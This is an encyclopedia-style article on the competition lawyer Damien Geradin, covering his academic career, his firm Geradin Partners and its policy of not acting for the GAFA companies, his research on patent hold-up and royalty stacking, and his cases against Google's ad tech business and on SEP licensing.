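# Damien Geradin: career, casework and writings in EU competition law

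## Education, university posts and law firms

Damien Geradin (born 1966) is a competition lawyer and professor of competition law and economics at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He is the founding partner of Geradin Partners, a law firm that opened in Brussels in January 2020 and has since opened offices in six other cities. Outside the field, he is known mostly from news about Google and Apple, because his firm represents publishers and app developers in disputes with those companies. Competition lawyers already knew him for his books and articles and for co-founding the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics*.

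### How EU competition law works in practice

Much of Geradin's practice concerns Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a firm to hold a dominant market position but prohibits it from abusing that position, for example by shutting out rivals or imposing unfair terms on customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main enforcer. It can open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint, inspect a company's premises, order the conduct to stop and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also close a case without finding a breach by making the company's promises to change its conduct legally binding. National competition authorities apply the same article in their own countries. A company that the Commission fines can appeal to the EU's General Court and then, on points of law only, to the Court of Justice.

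A complainant is a company or association that asks an authority to act against another company. It supplies evidence from inside the market and argues why the conduct is illegal. The Commission may reject a complaint because other cases matter more, but it must give reasons, and the complainant can challenge the rejection in court. If the case goes ahead, the complainant can comment on a version of the charges with the business secrets removed. It does not control the case or receive any of the fine, which goes into the EU budget. A business that wants compensation has to sue in a national court. Complaints, interventions in appeals and damages claims are therefore separate jobs, and a law firm that works for complainants tends to offer all three.

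The United Kingdom left this system at the end of 2020. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces a very similar British rule, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal in London hears opt-out collective actions, which are damages claims that cover every member of a class except those who ask to leave. In both the EU and the UK, the authority usually intervenes late. John Cassels, a competition partner at the law firm Fieldfisher, told the magazine Legal Business in *Tech giants* that antitrust rules control conduct after the event, whereas newer laws such as the EU's Digital Markets Act set duties in advance.

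### Degrees and university posts

Damien Geradin's profile in the legal directory Chambers lists an LLM (a postgraduate law degree) from King's College London in 1990, a doctorate in law from Cambridge in 1995 and a period at Yale Law School in 1997 as a Fulbright scholar, on the US government's academic exchange programme. Geradin Partners supplied that text, and most of his biographies use much the same wording, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

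Geradin was a full professor at the University of Liège in Belgium and founded its master's programme in EU competition and intellectual property law, according to the Liege Competition and Innovation Institute, in *The Liege School of Competition*. The institute counts him in a line of Liège competition scholars that includes René Joliet, later a judge at the Court of Justice. The institute has an interest in claiming such a tradition, but the faculty's law journal describes the same line in more detail. Bois (2023), in *Les développements d'un département universitaire comme illustration de l'intégration par le droit*, recounts that Joliet wanted competition cases decided on economic analysis of the market as well as on the treaty rules, and that Geradin and his colleague Nicolas Petit continued this approach. Their work led to closer ties with the university's business school and, in 2013,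 to the creation of the institute.

Bois also identifies the central problem in Geradin's research in those years. The EU was opening state monopolies such as post, telecoms and energy to competition, which raised the question of whether ordinary competition law could police the former monopolists or whether each sector needed its own rules. Roughly the same question arose two decades later about digital platforms.

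By about 2015 he held two professorships, at Tilburg and at George Mason University School of Law in the Washington area. The Liège institute and the International Center for Law & Economics, in its profile *Damien Geradin*, both list these as his posts and his other university posts as visiting ones. Later biographies still mention Tilburg but not George Mason. Informa Connect's March 2025 conference profile, *Damien Geradin*, calls him a "tenured professor" at Tilburg, which would make the post permanent. But the same profile gives his firm ten lawyers and two offices at a time when it was several times larger, so it is not reliable. The Capitol Forum, in *Your Host Damien Geradin*, and Chambers both give his title simply as professor.

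Tilburg also houses TILEC, the Tilburg Law and Economics Center, where lawyers and economists study competition and regulation together. The economist Eric van Damme directed it from 2002 to 2011, according to his Tilburg University staff page, *Eric Damme, van*. Geradin published a working paper in the centre's discussion series in 2011 and wrote two articles with van Damme and Lapo Filistrucchi on two-sided markets, in which one business serves two groups that need each other, such as a newspaper's readers and advertisers.

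His longest visiting post was at the College of Europe in Bruges, a postgraduate school for EU studies, where he was a visiting professor for 15 years. He also held visiting professorships at Columbia, Harvard, Michigan and UCLA. Chambers now lists a visiting professorship at Yale as well, but his older profile at the International Center for Law & Economics describes him as a Fulbright scholar and visiting lecturer there. The more modest title fits the 1997 entry better. In Britain, Chambers and The Capitol Forum place him as a visitor at University College London, while Informa Connect places him at the University of East Anglia. He may have held both posts.

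### From Howrey to Geradin Partners

Geradin practised law while teaching. His earlier firms included Howrey, an American firm that dissolved in 2011, and then the Brussels office of Covington & Burling, as The Global Legal Post reported in *Geradin Partners promotes former CMA lawyer to partnership in London growth push*. Covington (2014) named him as part of its EU competition team when it announced two new partners in April of that year. One of them was Peter Camesasca, a former colleague of his from Howrey.

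In 2015, Geradin left Covington, where he was co-head of EU litigation, to start EDGE Legal Thinking, a boutique (a small firm that does one kind of work). According to The Global Legal Post's *Boutique trend hits DLA and Covington*, he promised independent advice on EU competition law to companies, institutions and other law firms. He later became a partner at Euclid Law, another competition boutique, with offices in London and Brussels.

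Geradin's court work goes beyond cases against large companies. The International Bar Association's *Speaker details* for a 2023 conference credits him with a part in *Huawei v. ZTE*, the leading EU judgment on competition law and standard-essential patents (patents that anyone who follows a technical standard must use), and in the cartel case *Samsung SDI v. Commission*. He also litigated a dozen trade cases for the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit.

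Competition Policy International, a trade news site, reported that Geradin Partners launched on 13 January 2020. The firm took over Euclid's Brussels office, with two partners, one counsel (a senior lawyer below partner) and seven associates. Chambers' profile of Geradin goes straight from Covington to Euclid, and the International Bar Association's goes straight from Covington to Geradin Partners, so both omit EDGE. But the firm's announcement of its Paris office, carried by Legal Funding Journal, dates the Brussels office to 2015, which matches EDGE. The firm therefore seems to count EDGE, Euclid's Brussels office and Geradin Partners as one practice under successive names.

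On 29 April 2020 the firm started a blog on platforms, competition and privacy, The Platform Law Blog (2020). Another post that day dealt with Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, which let advertising companies follow users from site to site, from Chrome. Publishers that depend on advertising had a good deal at stake. The firm already represented news publishers, so the blog's commentary has come from lawyers with an interest in the subject since it began, though that does not make it wrong. The firm also set up what it called the first dedicated platform law practice, covering competition law, regulation and privacy together. According to Competition Policy International's summary of the announcement, the practice drew on the lawyers' experience of advising both platforms and the businesses that rely on them.

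### The client policy

From the start, the firm said it would not work for any "GAFA" company (Google, Apple, Facebook or Amazon). City AM reported the same position in *Leading with insight* in October 2024 and named some of the firm's clients on the other side: the dating company Match Group, News Corporation, Bauer Media, the tradesman-finding site Checkatrade and the Coalition for App Fairness, an association of app developers.

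The policy is a commercial choice, and no regulator requires it. As stated, it covers all work for the four companies, even a harmless merger filing or a contract, so the firm gives up some of the richest clients in the market. In return it can take a complaint against any of them. Bar rules generally stop lawyers from acting against a current client in a connected matter, and American rules also require consent when the matters are unrelated. Large firms also dislike suing a client that sends them regular work. A firm that works both for and against big technology companies settles such conflicts case by case, perhaps defending Amazon while advising a company with a grievance against Apple, but each company it takes on as a client is one fewer it can oppose. In 2022 Legal Business listed Covington, Geradin's old firm, among Amazon's advisers, Freshfields and Gibson Dunn among Apple's, and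 Slaughter and May among Google's. Tom Smith, a London partner at Geradin Partners, told the magazine that the big technology companies needed a "massive roster" of law firms to keep up with their competition cases. As they hire more firms, fewer experienced ones are free to act against these companies.

The policy applies only to four named companies, which do not include Microsoft or any smaller platform. It also does not rule out defending companies accused of abuse of dominance. In July 2025, the firm announced that it had acted for Corning, the American glass maker, in such an investigation by the Commission (Geradin Partners, 2025).

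Smith told City AM that Geradin Partners is "the only firm on the challenger side of the Big Tech debate", which is hard to accept as it stands. Hausfeld, a claimant firm with offices across Europe and the United States, regularly acts against the same four companies. It describes itself on its web page *Technology data breach* as one of the few firms without such conflicts. Geradin Partners later hired one of Hausfeld's partners for this kind of work.

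Such a policy also ties the firm's income to one side of a public argument. Smith told City AM that the new British regime for digital markets was a good thing because it would curb the digital giants' market power, and that the firm was helping companies prepare for it and benefit from it. He may well be right about the regime, but stricter rules for the four companies also mean more work for lawyers who act against them. Lawyers who defend those companies likewise have clients who would prefer lighter rules.

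### Growth since 2020

Smith, a former legal director at the CMA, joined in May 2021 and helped to set up the London office. He had led the CMA's Digital Markets Taskforce, which in December 2020 proposed much of what became that British regime. Three other senior CMA lawyers joined around the same time or later: Stijn Huijts, David Gallagher and Anthony Ojukwu. Gallagher had moved from the CMA to Harbour, a litigation funder, which pays the costs of a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. His experience suited the firm's turn towards collective actions, which rarely go ahead without such funding. When Gallagher became a partner in 2023, Geradin told The Global Legal Post that the firm would keep investing in this work.

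The Paris office opened in April 2024 under Marc Barennes, who had spent more than 15 years at the Commission and the Court of Justice. Geradin said the firm opened it partly because having lawyers in France, as well as in England and the Netherlands, would let it offer each client a choice of where to sue. The firm's announcement dates the Amsterdam office to 2023, but Legal 500's directory entry, *Geradin Partners*, dates it to 2024. The Helsinki office opened in October 2024. Berlin and Cologne followed in September 2025 under Thomas Höppner, the partner from Hausfeld, and Thomas Funke, from Osborne Clarke. PYMNTS's *Geradin Partners Expands Across Europe With German Launch and Senior Hires* (2025) reported that the firm had more than 50 lawyers by then.

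| Date | Offices | Size | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2020 | Brussels | 2 partners, 1 counsel, 7 associates | Competition Policy International |
| 2023 | Brussels, London | 5 partners | The Global Legal Post |
| April 2024 | Brussels, London, Amsterdam, Paris | 20 specialists, including 7 partners | Legal Funding Journal |
| September 2025 | The same four, with Helsinki, Berlin and Cologne | More than 50 lawyers, including 17 partners | PYMNTS |

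Some of the newer recruits do work largely unrelated to complaints. Daniel Baker joined in Brussels in 2025 to handle merger control, the review that large takeovers need before going ahead. In The Global Legal Post's *Geradin Partners makes double partner hire in Brussels*, Geradin called growing that practice a key objective. Damian Collins, a former British minister for the digital economy, joined in London to lead a public policy team, so the firm now advises clients on legislation as well as cases. Chambers' 2026 global guide, in which Band 1 is the highest, places Geradin in Band 4 for EU competition work in Belgium and Band 3 for claimants' competition litigation in the UK.

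Geradin Partners has continued to recruit from competition authorities. Sanna Syrjälä, deputy director general for competition at the Finnish authority, agreed to join the firm's Helsinki office as senior counsel from 1 February 2026, after nearly twenty years as an enforcer, according to PYMNTS's *Geradin Partners Expands Competition Practice with Senior Counsel Hire* (2025).

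## Books and articles on regulation, patents and cartels

Geradin has written or co-written more than 20 books and 140 chapters and articles, according to an author note on the bookseller Alibris's site. The main books apply economics to competition law. He has argued longest in print about patents on technical standards, and he has also acted for companies in court on this subject.

### Books and the journal

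Geradin and David Luff edited *The WTO and Global Convergence in Telecommunications and Audio-Visual Services*, a collection on how international trade law applies to telephone and broadcasting services as the two markets merge. Its subject is close to Geradin's research at Liège on former state monopolies.

His other main books are for reference and teaching. *Global Competition Law and Economics*, a casebook written with the Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge, teaches the law through decided cases and compares how different jurisdictions treat the same conduct. A promotional blurb on the site of the Dutch bookseller Jongbloed describes it as the only "truly comparative and economically sophisticated" casebook in its field.

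Oxford University Press published *EU Competition Law and Economics*, a treatise by Geradin and co-authors, in 2012. Jongbloed lists what appears to be the same book under an older title, with "EC" for "EU", and describes it as the first treatise to use economic reasoning throughout its account of the Commission's decisions and the Court of Justice's case law. *EU Cartel Law and Economics*, which Geradin wrote with Cedric Argenton and Andreas Stephan, covers secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets. It starts from the premise that economic theory has fundamentally influenced the last 15 years of EU competition law.

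Geradin founded the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics* in March 2004 with J. Gregory Sidak of the consultancy Criterion Economics, and the two were its first editors. Oxford University Press published the first issue a year later. The peer-reviewed quarterly has published several papers in the patent dispute that occupied Geradin from 2006.

### Hold-up and royalty stacking

Any 4G phone works on any 4G network because all manufacturers build to one technical standard, LTE, which includes more than 4,700 standard-essential patents (SEPs). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which wrote the standard, asks each SEP owner for an irrevocable promise to license its patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, ETSI looks for another technology or stops work on the standard. But ETSI does not check whether the patents are valid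 or really essential, and its policy does not define FRAND. Owners and manufacturers have to bargain over the price and often end up in court.

Hold-up means demanding more once the other side is locked in. Suppose a phone maker earns a margin of €50 on each phone, and a patented feature is worth €1 more per phone than the best free alternative. If the two sides bargain before the maker settles its design, they have €1 to divide, and equally skilled bargainers would agree on a royalty of 50 cents. If they bargain after the maker has launched the phone, cannot redesign it and has lost a patent case, an injunction (a court order to stop selling) would cost the maker the whole €50. Equally skilled bargainers would then split that sum, giving a royalty of €25 for the same feature.

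Royalty stacking occurs when one product carries many royalties. In another invented example, a maker would sell 100,000 phones a year without royalties and 1,000 fewer for each euro of royalty per phone. A single owner of all the patents would earn most by charging €50, which gives sales of 50,000 phones and royalties of €2.5 million. Four separate owners would each settle on €20. Royalties would then total €80 per phone, sales would fall to 20,000, and the four owners would share only €1.6 million. Everyone loses because each owner ignores the sales that the other three lose because of its royalty. Augustin Cournot described the problem in 1838.

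Lemley and Shapiro (2007), a Stanford law professor and a Berkeley economist, made the best-known case for reform in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*. They modelled licence talks in which both sides know what will happen if the talks fail. The royalty depends on the value of the feature, the maker's margin, the odds that a court upholds the patent, the cost of redesign, the sales lost in the meantime and each side's bargaining skill. They found the largest overcharges for weak patents on minor features of high-margin products, and argued that stacking multiplies the damage. They wanted courts to calculate royalties differently and to delay injunctions so that makers have time to redesign. They expressly left out the licensing of whole portfolios, which is how large SEP owners usually license.

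### The evidence for stacking

By then Geradin was already writing on the patent owners' side of the debate. *Standardization and Technological Innovation* (Geradin, 2006) considered the proper way to reward innovators, and Geradin and Rato (2007) offered what they called a dissonant view of hold-up, stacking and FRAND in the *European Competition Journal*. In January 2007 he examined the evidence on royalty stacking with two economists from the consultancy LECG. Their paper, *Royalty Stacking in High Tech Industries* (Geradin, Layne-Farrar and Padilla, 2007), concluded that stacking was "more myth than reality".

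They began with three conditions that must all hold before stacking can occur: the patents must complement each other, there must be many of them, and many different owners must hold them. They then tested 3G mobile technology. If stacking does harm, a company that has to deal with many patent owners should be worth less than a similar company that deals with a few. Licence contracts are secret, so they instead calculated the share of each company's citations to other firms' patents that went to the top four firms. Their data covered 63 listed companies between 1980 and 2005.

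Geradin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. For the 44 companies that both did research and made equipment, value rose with concentration, as the stacking theory predicts, but the estimate was 1.12 with a standard error (its margin of uncertainty) of 1.33. They took this as a sign that the problem was absent, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion, since it is compatible with a sizeable effect as well as with none. The sample also left out manufacturers with no relevant patents, which stacking would probably hurt most because they have nothing to trade in a cross-licence.

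A simpler finding in the same paper is more persuasive. On average, 86% of a company's citations went to four firms, and four firms also held about three-quarters of the patents declared essential to the European version of 3G. With so few large owners, the third condition barely held. The paper also questioned a figure used by its opponents, Lemley and Shapiro, who had written in an earlier draft that the royalties sought for 3G phones came to 130% of the phone's price. Geradin and his co-authors could not find the figure in the source cited. Lemley told them that it came from a graduate student's research and offered to send the paper once he located it. Geradin and his co-authors also pointed out that companies were licensing the technology and selling it widely.

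Geradin and his co-authors also attacked the theory with a model in which the manufacturer's profit before royalties is fixed and it makes the same product whatever the royalties, as long as they do not exceed that profit. A single patent owner would take the whole profit, and four owners would take the same total between them, so splitting up the patents does not change total royalties. The model shows that Lemley and Shapiro's result depends on their assumptions. But it assumes fixed output, which excludes the harm in Cournot's problem, where sales fall as royalties rise.

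In the published article, *The Complements Problem within Standard Setting* (2008), Geradin, Layne-Farrar and Padilla were more careful. They accepted that the theoretical arguments for royalty stacking "have withstood the test of time" but called the evidence "weak at best". They now asked whether stacking was common and costly enough to justify changing the law, and concluded that it was not.

By 2008 both sides agreed that stacking could happen, but they disagreed about what to do while nobody could see the licence contracts. Lemley and Shapiro thought the theory, their case studies and a survey of American court awards were enough to justify limits on injunctions. Geradin and his co-authors wanted proof of widespread harm first. They thought companies could solve much of the problem themselves by swapping licences or pooling their patents at one price. They also warned that, without the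 threat of an injunction, manufacturers would have less reason to take a licence before being sued.

Geradin developed this last point in a chapter on "reverse hold-ups", the risks that innovators face from manufacturers, in a Swedish Competition Authority volume by Fredenberg, Egyedi and colleagues (2010). His casebook co-author, Elhauge (2008), went further in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?*, arguing that the royalties in the hold-up models were often below the best rate for society. Hartline and Barblan (2016) took the same side in *Debunking the Royalty Stacking Theory*, using later evidence from the mobile market.

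### Huawei v ZTE

A German lawsuit brought the same argument over injunctions to the Court of Justice. Huawei owned a patent essential to LTE and had promised to license it on FRAND terms. ZTE sold LTE equipment without a licence. The companies talked from November 2010 to March 2011. Huawei named a royalty and ZTE asked for a cross-licence, but neither made a complete offer, and Huawei sued in Düsseldorf that April.

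The German judges had two tests to choose from, and the tests gave opposite results. Under a 2009 German ruling, ZTE could resist an injunction only if it had made an unconditional offer and behaved as if it already had a licence, which it had not. The European Commission, in a case against Samsung, seemed to treat an injunction as abusive whenever the manufacturer was willing to negotiate, and ZTE was willing. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Huawei v ZTE* (2015) judgment, the judges took neither test and set out a sequence for both sides:

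1. The patent owner alerts the user, identifies the patent and explains how the user infringes it.
2. The user states that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, with the royalty and the method of calculating it.
4. The user responds diligently and in good faith, without delaying tactics.
5. If the user does not accept the offer, it promptly makes a written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
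6. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, a user that is already using the patent provides security, such as a bank guarantee, which also covers past use.

After that, the patent owner and the user may jointly ask an independent third party to set the royalty. An owner that has completed its steps does not abuse a dominant position by seeking an injunction against a user that has not responded properly. The user may still argue that the patent is invalid or not essential. The sequence applies only to injunctions and product recalls, so an owner can claim damages for past use without following it.

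The judgment lists "D. Geradin, avocat" among the five lawyers for Huawei, the patent owner. Acting for a patent owner was consistent with his articles up to then.

### Later papers on licensing

Five years later, in *SEP Licensing After Two Decades of Legal Wrangling*, Geradin (2020) welcomed the duties the ruling placed on both sides but pointed out that its steps do not guarantee a resolution. If the parties cannot agree after an offer and counter-offer, they "may" go to a third party but do not have to. He would have preferred a deadline, after which a court or arbitrator sets the terms. German courts also disagreed about whether a user must make a counter-offer when the patent owner's offer was not FRAND.

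He also discussed how courts should set a royalty. One method uses comparable licences, if any exist. The other, called top-down, starts with a total royalty for the whole standard and divides it among the owners by the strength of their portfolios. In his example, the total is 5% of a device's price and one company's portfolio is worth a fifth of the whole, so that company may charge at most 1%. One advantage he listed is that the method caps the total and "prevents royalty stacking", though in 2007 he had called stacking more myth than reality.

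Geradin took the manufacturers' side more openly in his next paper, written with Dimitrios Katsifis, on who is entitled to a patent licence. Its abstract appeared in May 2021 on the blog Comparative Patent Remedies, in *Geradin and Katsifis on End-Product versus Component-Level Licensing* (2021). Nokia licensed its patents to carmakers such as Daimler, but not to the suppliers that made the cars' communication units. Geradin and Katsifis argued that ETSI's policy obliges patent owners to license anyone who asks, including component makers, and that Article 102 leads to a similar result if the owner is dominant. They expected this to reduce transaction costs and help manufacturers innovate without weakening patent owners' incentives.

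Patent owners resist this because it could lower their royalties. To use invented figures again, a 1% royalty is €400 on a €40,000 car but €1 on a €100 communication unit. The Commission had put the question to its SEPs Expert Group, whose report lists Geradin among the members who sat in a personal capacity. According to PYMNTS's *SEP Expert Group Report*, the group favoured licensing at one level of the supply chain, with the same royalty for a given product whichever level that was, and with the cost passed on to later buyers. If courts could enforce a uniform royalty, most of the €399 difference would disappear. The column doubted that manufacturers wanted this, and said that the usual aim of component-level licensing is to reduce royalties.

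Langus and Lipatov (2022), in *Efficient level of SEPs licensing*, argued on economic grounds that patent owners should choose which level of the supply chain to license. Nokia and Daimler settled in 2021, before the Court of Justice could rule on the question. Ghafele (2025), in *Licensing of Standard Essential Patents in the Value Web*, found that owners still commonly license only the makers of end products.

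Geradin's policy position on patent owners changed. In 2007 he opposed reforms that would weaken their bargaining position, but by 2021 he wanted to take away a choice they valued highly. The papers do not flatly contradict each other, because the early ones were about whether total royalties were too high and the 2021 paper was about who may ask for a licence. The 2020 article did not revisit the 3G evidence. It treated royalty stacking as something a court should guard against when it sets a rate, and a person can hold that view without thinking that stacking did the mobile industry much harm.

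### Slovak Telekom v Commission

His other major case of this period concerned Slovak Telekom, a former state monopoly that owned the copper lines into Slovak homes. The national regulator had ordered the company to let rivals use those lines. In 2014 the Commission found that Slovak Telekom had abused its dominant position between 2005 and 2010 by withholding network information from rivals, imposing unfair terms and setting prices at which an equally efficient competitor would have made a loss. The Commission fined the company and its parent, Deutsche Telekom.

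In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2021), Geradin appears with the barrister Robert O'Donoghue as counsel for Slovak Telekom, a dominant company in dispute with the Commission. They relied on *Bronner*, a 1998 case about a newspaper that wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network. Under *Bronner*, a refusal of access is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, has no objective justification and concerns something indispensable, with no real or potential substitute. Slovak Telekom argued that the Commission had never proved that the company's lines were indispensable. It also argued that applying *Bronner* to outright refusals but not to access on bad terms would treat the milder conduct more harshly.

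The Court rejected this. *Bronner* sets a strict test because forcing a company to share what it built for itself interferes with its property and freedom of contract, and may discourage investment. Slovak Telekom already had to give access, so an order to improve the terms would interfere much less. The Court dismissed the appeal on 25 March 2021, which left a joint fine of about €38 million on the two companies and a further €19 million on Deutsche Telekom alone (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses the appeals*, 2021).

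Geradin lost, but the ruling is useful to the clients he has taken on since, because an app developer that is already on a platform and objects to its terms does not have to prove that the platform is indispensable. Wiggin's *CJEU decision in the Slovak Telecom case*, by a lawyer who worked on the company's defence at an earlier stage, also discusses what the judgment means for digital platforms.

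### Clients, funding and scholarship

Advocates General, who advise the Court of Justice before it rules, have cited Geradin's academic work several times, according to his International Bar Association profile. Because his work reaches judges, it matters who paid for the research and whom he was representing when he wrote it.

The 2007 stacking paper acknowledges financial support from Qualcomm and states that the opinions are the authors' own. Qualcomm owned many of the patents in question. Six companies, including Nokia and Ericsson, complained to the Commission that Qualcomm's royalties broke its FRAND promise, and the Commission opened formal proceedings in October 2007, nine months after the paper came out. It closed them in 2009 without a finding. An article with Layne-Farrar, *The Logic and Limits of Ex Ante Competition in a Standard-Setting Environment*, also acknowledges Qualcomm.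 On the other side of the debate, Lemley and Shapiro thank Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP for funding. Most of these companies had an interest in cheaper patents, and each paper's conclusion suited its funders.

The author note to the 2020 article is vaguer. Geradin writes that he "has represented a range of SEP holders and implementers over the years", without naming them. The article discusses at length *Huawei v ZTE*, in which he had represented Huawei. It also criticises the English judgment in *Unwired Planet v Huawei*, where Huawei was the alleged infringer. The judge had held, in effect, that a royalty reflecting the value of the patents is non-discriminatory even if a similar company pays less. Geradin called this "plainly wrong", arguing that on the judge's reading "non-discriminatory" adds almost nothing to "fair and reasonable". He may be right, but the note does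 not reveal that the losing side on that point was a former client, which a reader would want to know.

Scholars who also practise are usually defended on the grounds that disclosure and open argument let readers judge for themselves. They also know the cases first-hand, as few full-time academics do. The defence is strong for the 2007 paper, whose authors named their funder and printed their full results, so readers can see how uncertain the estimates were. It is weaker when the disclosure is only a general note about unnamed clients, and no disclosure can show which questions a scholar chose not to write about.

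Geradin has acted for both patent owners and manufacturers and has published arguments that each side could use, which gives readers some reassurance that his writing on patent law is not one-sided. His writing on digital platforms offers less reassurance because his firm does not work for the GAFA companies. Some of it also comes from within the firm, as he has produced a book with Konstantina Bania, who is a partner there and a law lecturer at the University of Sheffield, according to Bayshore Books.

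## Cases for publishers and app developers against Google and Apple

The disputes over Google's advertising technology and Apple's App Store both involve a company that runs a marketplace, sets its rules and takes a share of each sale. Geradin began writing about Google's ad tech before he founded his firm, which later used the same arguments in a complaint and claims for damages.

### How an ad reaches a newspaper's page

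When a reader opens a newspaper's web page, software often auctions the ad space on it before the page finishes loading. The newspaper's ad server decides which ad fills the space, the advertiser's buying tool places bids, and an ad exchange runs the auction. Google owns a leading product at each stage, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025). Its ad server is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), its exchange is AdX, and its buying tools are Google Ads and DV360.

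A bookshop might use Google Ads to reach women in their twenties who like books. When a reader opens a newspaper's web page, AdX sends the buying tools a bid request with the page's address, the newspaper's minimum price, the reader's IP address and a cookie code that identifies her browser. Geradin and Katsifis (2020) explained to the British competition authority in *Observations on CMA's Interim Report* that the tools have between 120 and 300 milliseconds to respond. Google Ads identifies the reader as part of the bookshop's target group and bids. If the bid wins, the bookshop's ad appears.

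Suppose Google Ads charges the bookshop €3 for a thousand views and wins the auction with a bid of €2.50. AdX keeps 20% of that bid, or 50 cents, and the newspaper receives €2. Google has kept €1 of the bookshop's €3, half through Google Ads and half through AdX. It has acted for both the buyer, who wants a low price, and the seller, who wants a high one, and has also run the auction between them.

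### The argument with Google's experts

Geradin wrote about this conflict of interest with Dimitrios Katsifis, a colleague at Euclid Law who moved with him to Geradin Partners. Their first article appeared in February 2019. They summarised it in *Trust me, I'm fair* (Geradin and Katsifis, 2020), writing that Google was probably dominant throughout ad tech and used its ad server to favour its own exchange.

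The favouritism began with the order in which DFP offered ad space to exchanges. DFP queued rival exchanges by an estimate of what each would pay, while only AdX could bid a live price for the particular reader. If the highest estimate for a rival was €2, AdX could buy the space shown to a reader worth €5 for slightly more than €2 and leave the less valuable readers to the others.

In about 2014, publishers found a way round this called header bidding, in which code in the web page requests live bids from several exchanges before it calls Google's ad server, DFP. But DFP then gave AdX the best of those bids as the price to beat, an advantage that became known as "last look". If a rival bid €1.80, AdX could win with €1.81, and the newspaper would lose 19 cents if AdX's bidder would have offered €2 in a sealed auction.

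In May 2020 Google sent the Australian competition authority a report by Daniel Bitton and Stephen Lewis, who also advised Google in competition investigations. Much of the report was a rebuttal of the two articles. Bitton and Lewis pointed out that DoubleClick had launched AdX's live bidding in 2007, so nobody could have designed it to hinder header bidding. Geradin and Katsifis (2020), in *Competition in ad tech*, replied that they had never said so. They argued that the advantage arose when publishers combined header bidding with the older system. Their argument was the stronger one, because a feature can be harmless at launch and still distort later auctions.

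Google said it removed last look in 2019, when it moved to a single auction in which the winner pays its own bid. It also stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google's buyers than for others, which many had done because Google Ads was often willing to pay more. In Google's tests, the new auction had a neutral or positive effect on publishers' revenue, while the analytics firm Adomik found that prices fell by about 10% in Britain and France. Geradin and Katsifis, who had relied on Google's help pages and dozens of interviews, were suspicious of the new pricing rule but acknowledged that they lacked the data to say whether revenue had fallen. Google's experts presumably had access to much better data but did not use any of it to rebut them.

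They also disagreed about the buying tool's 50 cents in the example. Google had told a US House of Representatives committee that advertisers pay no fees for Google Ads, but Bitton and Lewis accepted that Google Ads earns a margin. They justified the margin by the risk Google takes when it has to buy ad space by the view but the advertiser pays only for clicks. Geradin and Katsifis doubted that this risk was large for a company with so much data on who clicks.

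The underlying disagreement was about whom the tools should serve. Bitton and Lewis argued that a company working for readers, advertisers and publishers has good reason to balance their interests, and that a search engine needs a healthy web to search. Geradin and Katsifis compared an ad server to a seller's estate agent, who should get the highest price for the house and should not help the buyer. They added that Google needs publishers as a group but can still gain by taking more of their revenue. The estate-agent comparison works for the ad server and the buying tool, which each serve one side. It works less well for an exchange, which has to attract both sides, although few exchanges also bid in their own auctions.

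Google's experts called this kind of auction a "relatively small sales channel" and pointed to advertisers' spending on Facebook and Amazon. Geradin and Katsifis put spending on display ads across the open web at $46 billion in 2018, out of $237 billion for all digital advertising. Facebook's tools sell space on Facebook, so a newspaper can't use them to sell ads on its own pages. The British authority had estimated Google's share of publisher ad servers at more than 90%.

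Both 2020 submissions disclose that the two lawyers had consulted for several publishers, and state that they wrote on their own initiative.

### The publishers' complaint and the fine

On 11 February 2022 the European Publishers Council, an association of media groups, complained to the European Commission about Google's ad tech. It had instructed Geradin Partners to prepare the complaint (European Publishers Council (2022)). The Commission had already opened its investigation in June 2021, although PPC Land's *European Commission releases public Google adtech decision as structural remedies loom* (2026) credits the complaint with triggering it. The French competition authority had also fined Google over ad tech before the complaint. The European Commission's resulting decision, *Google* (2025), lists two other complainants, MOW and the ad tech company Equativ.

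The publishers now had evidence that Geradin and Katsifis had lacked in 2020, because American litigation had made some of Google's internal documents public. In its summary of the complaint, the European Publishers Council cited a 2017 Google analysis showing that exchanges in header bidding paid publishers 80% more on average than AdX did. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the ad space each exchange sold. The publishers also quoted a Google employee who compared the company's position to Goldman or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

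The Commission sent Google formal charges in June 2023. Google replied in *The European Commission announcement about our advertising technology* (2023) that many firms serve both advertisers and publishers, that both sides benefit, and that customers have plenty of choice. It called a forced sale of part of its business disproportionate.

On 5 September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. It found that Google was dominant in publisher ad servers and in buying tools for the open web, and had abused both positions since at least 2014. DFP had favoured AdX, for example by passing it the best rival bid in advance. Google Ads and DV360 had also favoured AdX when placing bids, and Google Ads had mostly avoided rival exchanges. The finding on DFP is close to what Geradin and Katsifis had argued in 2019. Neither finding was that Google Ads charged a hidden margin. MLex reported that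 the fine came to just over 0.9% of the group's turnover, after a 60% increase for repeat offending. Google called the fine unjustified and said it would appeal (Tamsut, 2025, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*).

### Whether to break up Google's ad tech business

The Commission also ordered Google to end its conflicts of interest and gave it 60 days to say how. Its preliminary view was that only selling part of the business would achieve this. Under EU law, the Commission may order a sale only if no rule of conduct would be equally effective, or if every equally effective rule would burden the company more than the sale.

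In November 2025 Google offered to share live AdX bids with rival ad servers, drop the 2019 pricing rule, leave last look switched off and accept an independent trustee for three years, according to PPC Land. Its plan did not include a sale. In January 2026 Geradin, who had represented one of the complainants, called the proposals "entirely useless" on LinkedIn and predicted that the Commission would "no doubt" decide that "something structural is needed". He and Katsifis had already asked for a combination of structural and behavioural remedies in their 2020 submission to the British authority.

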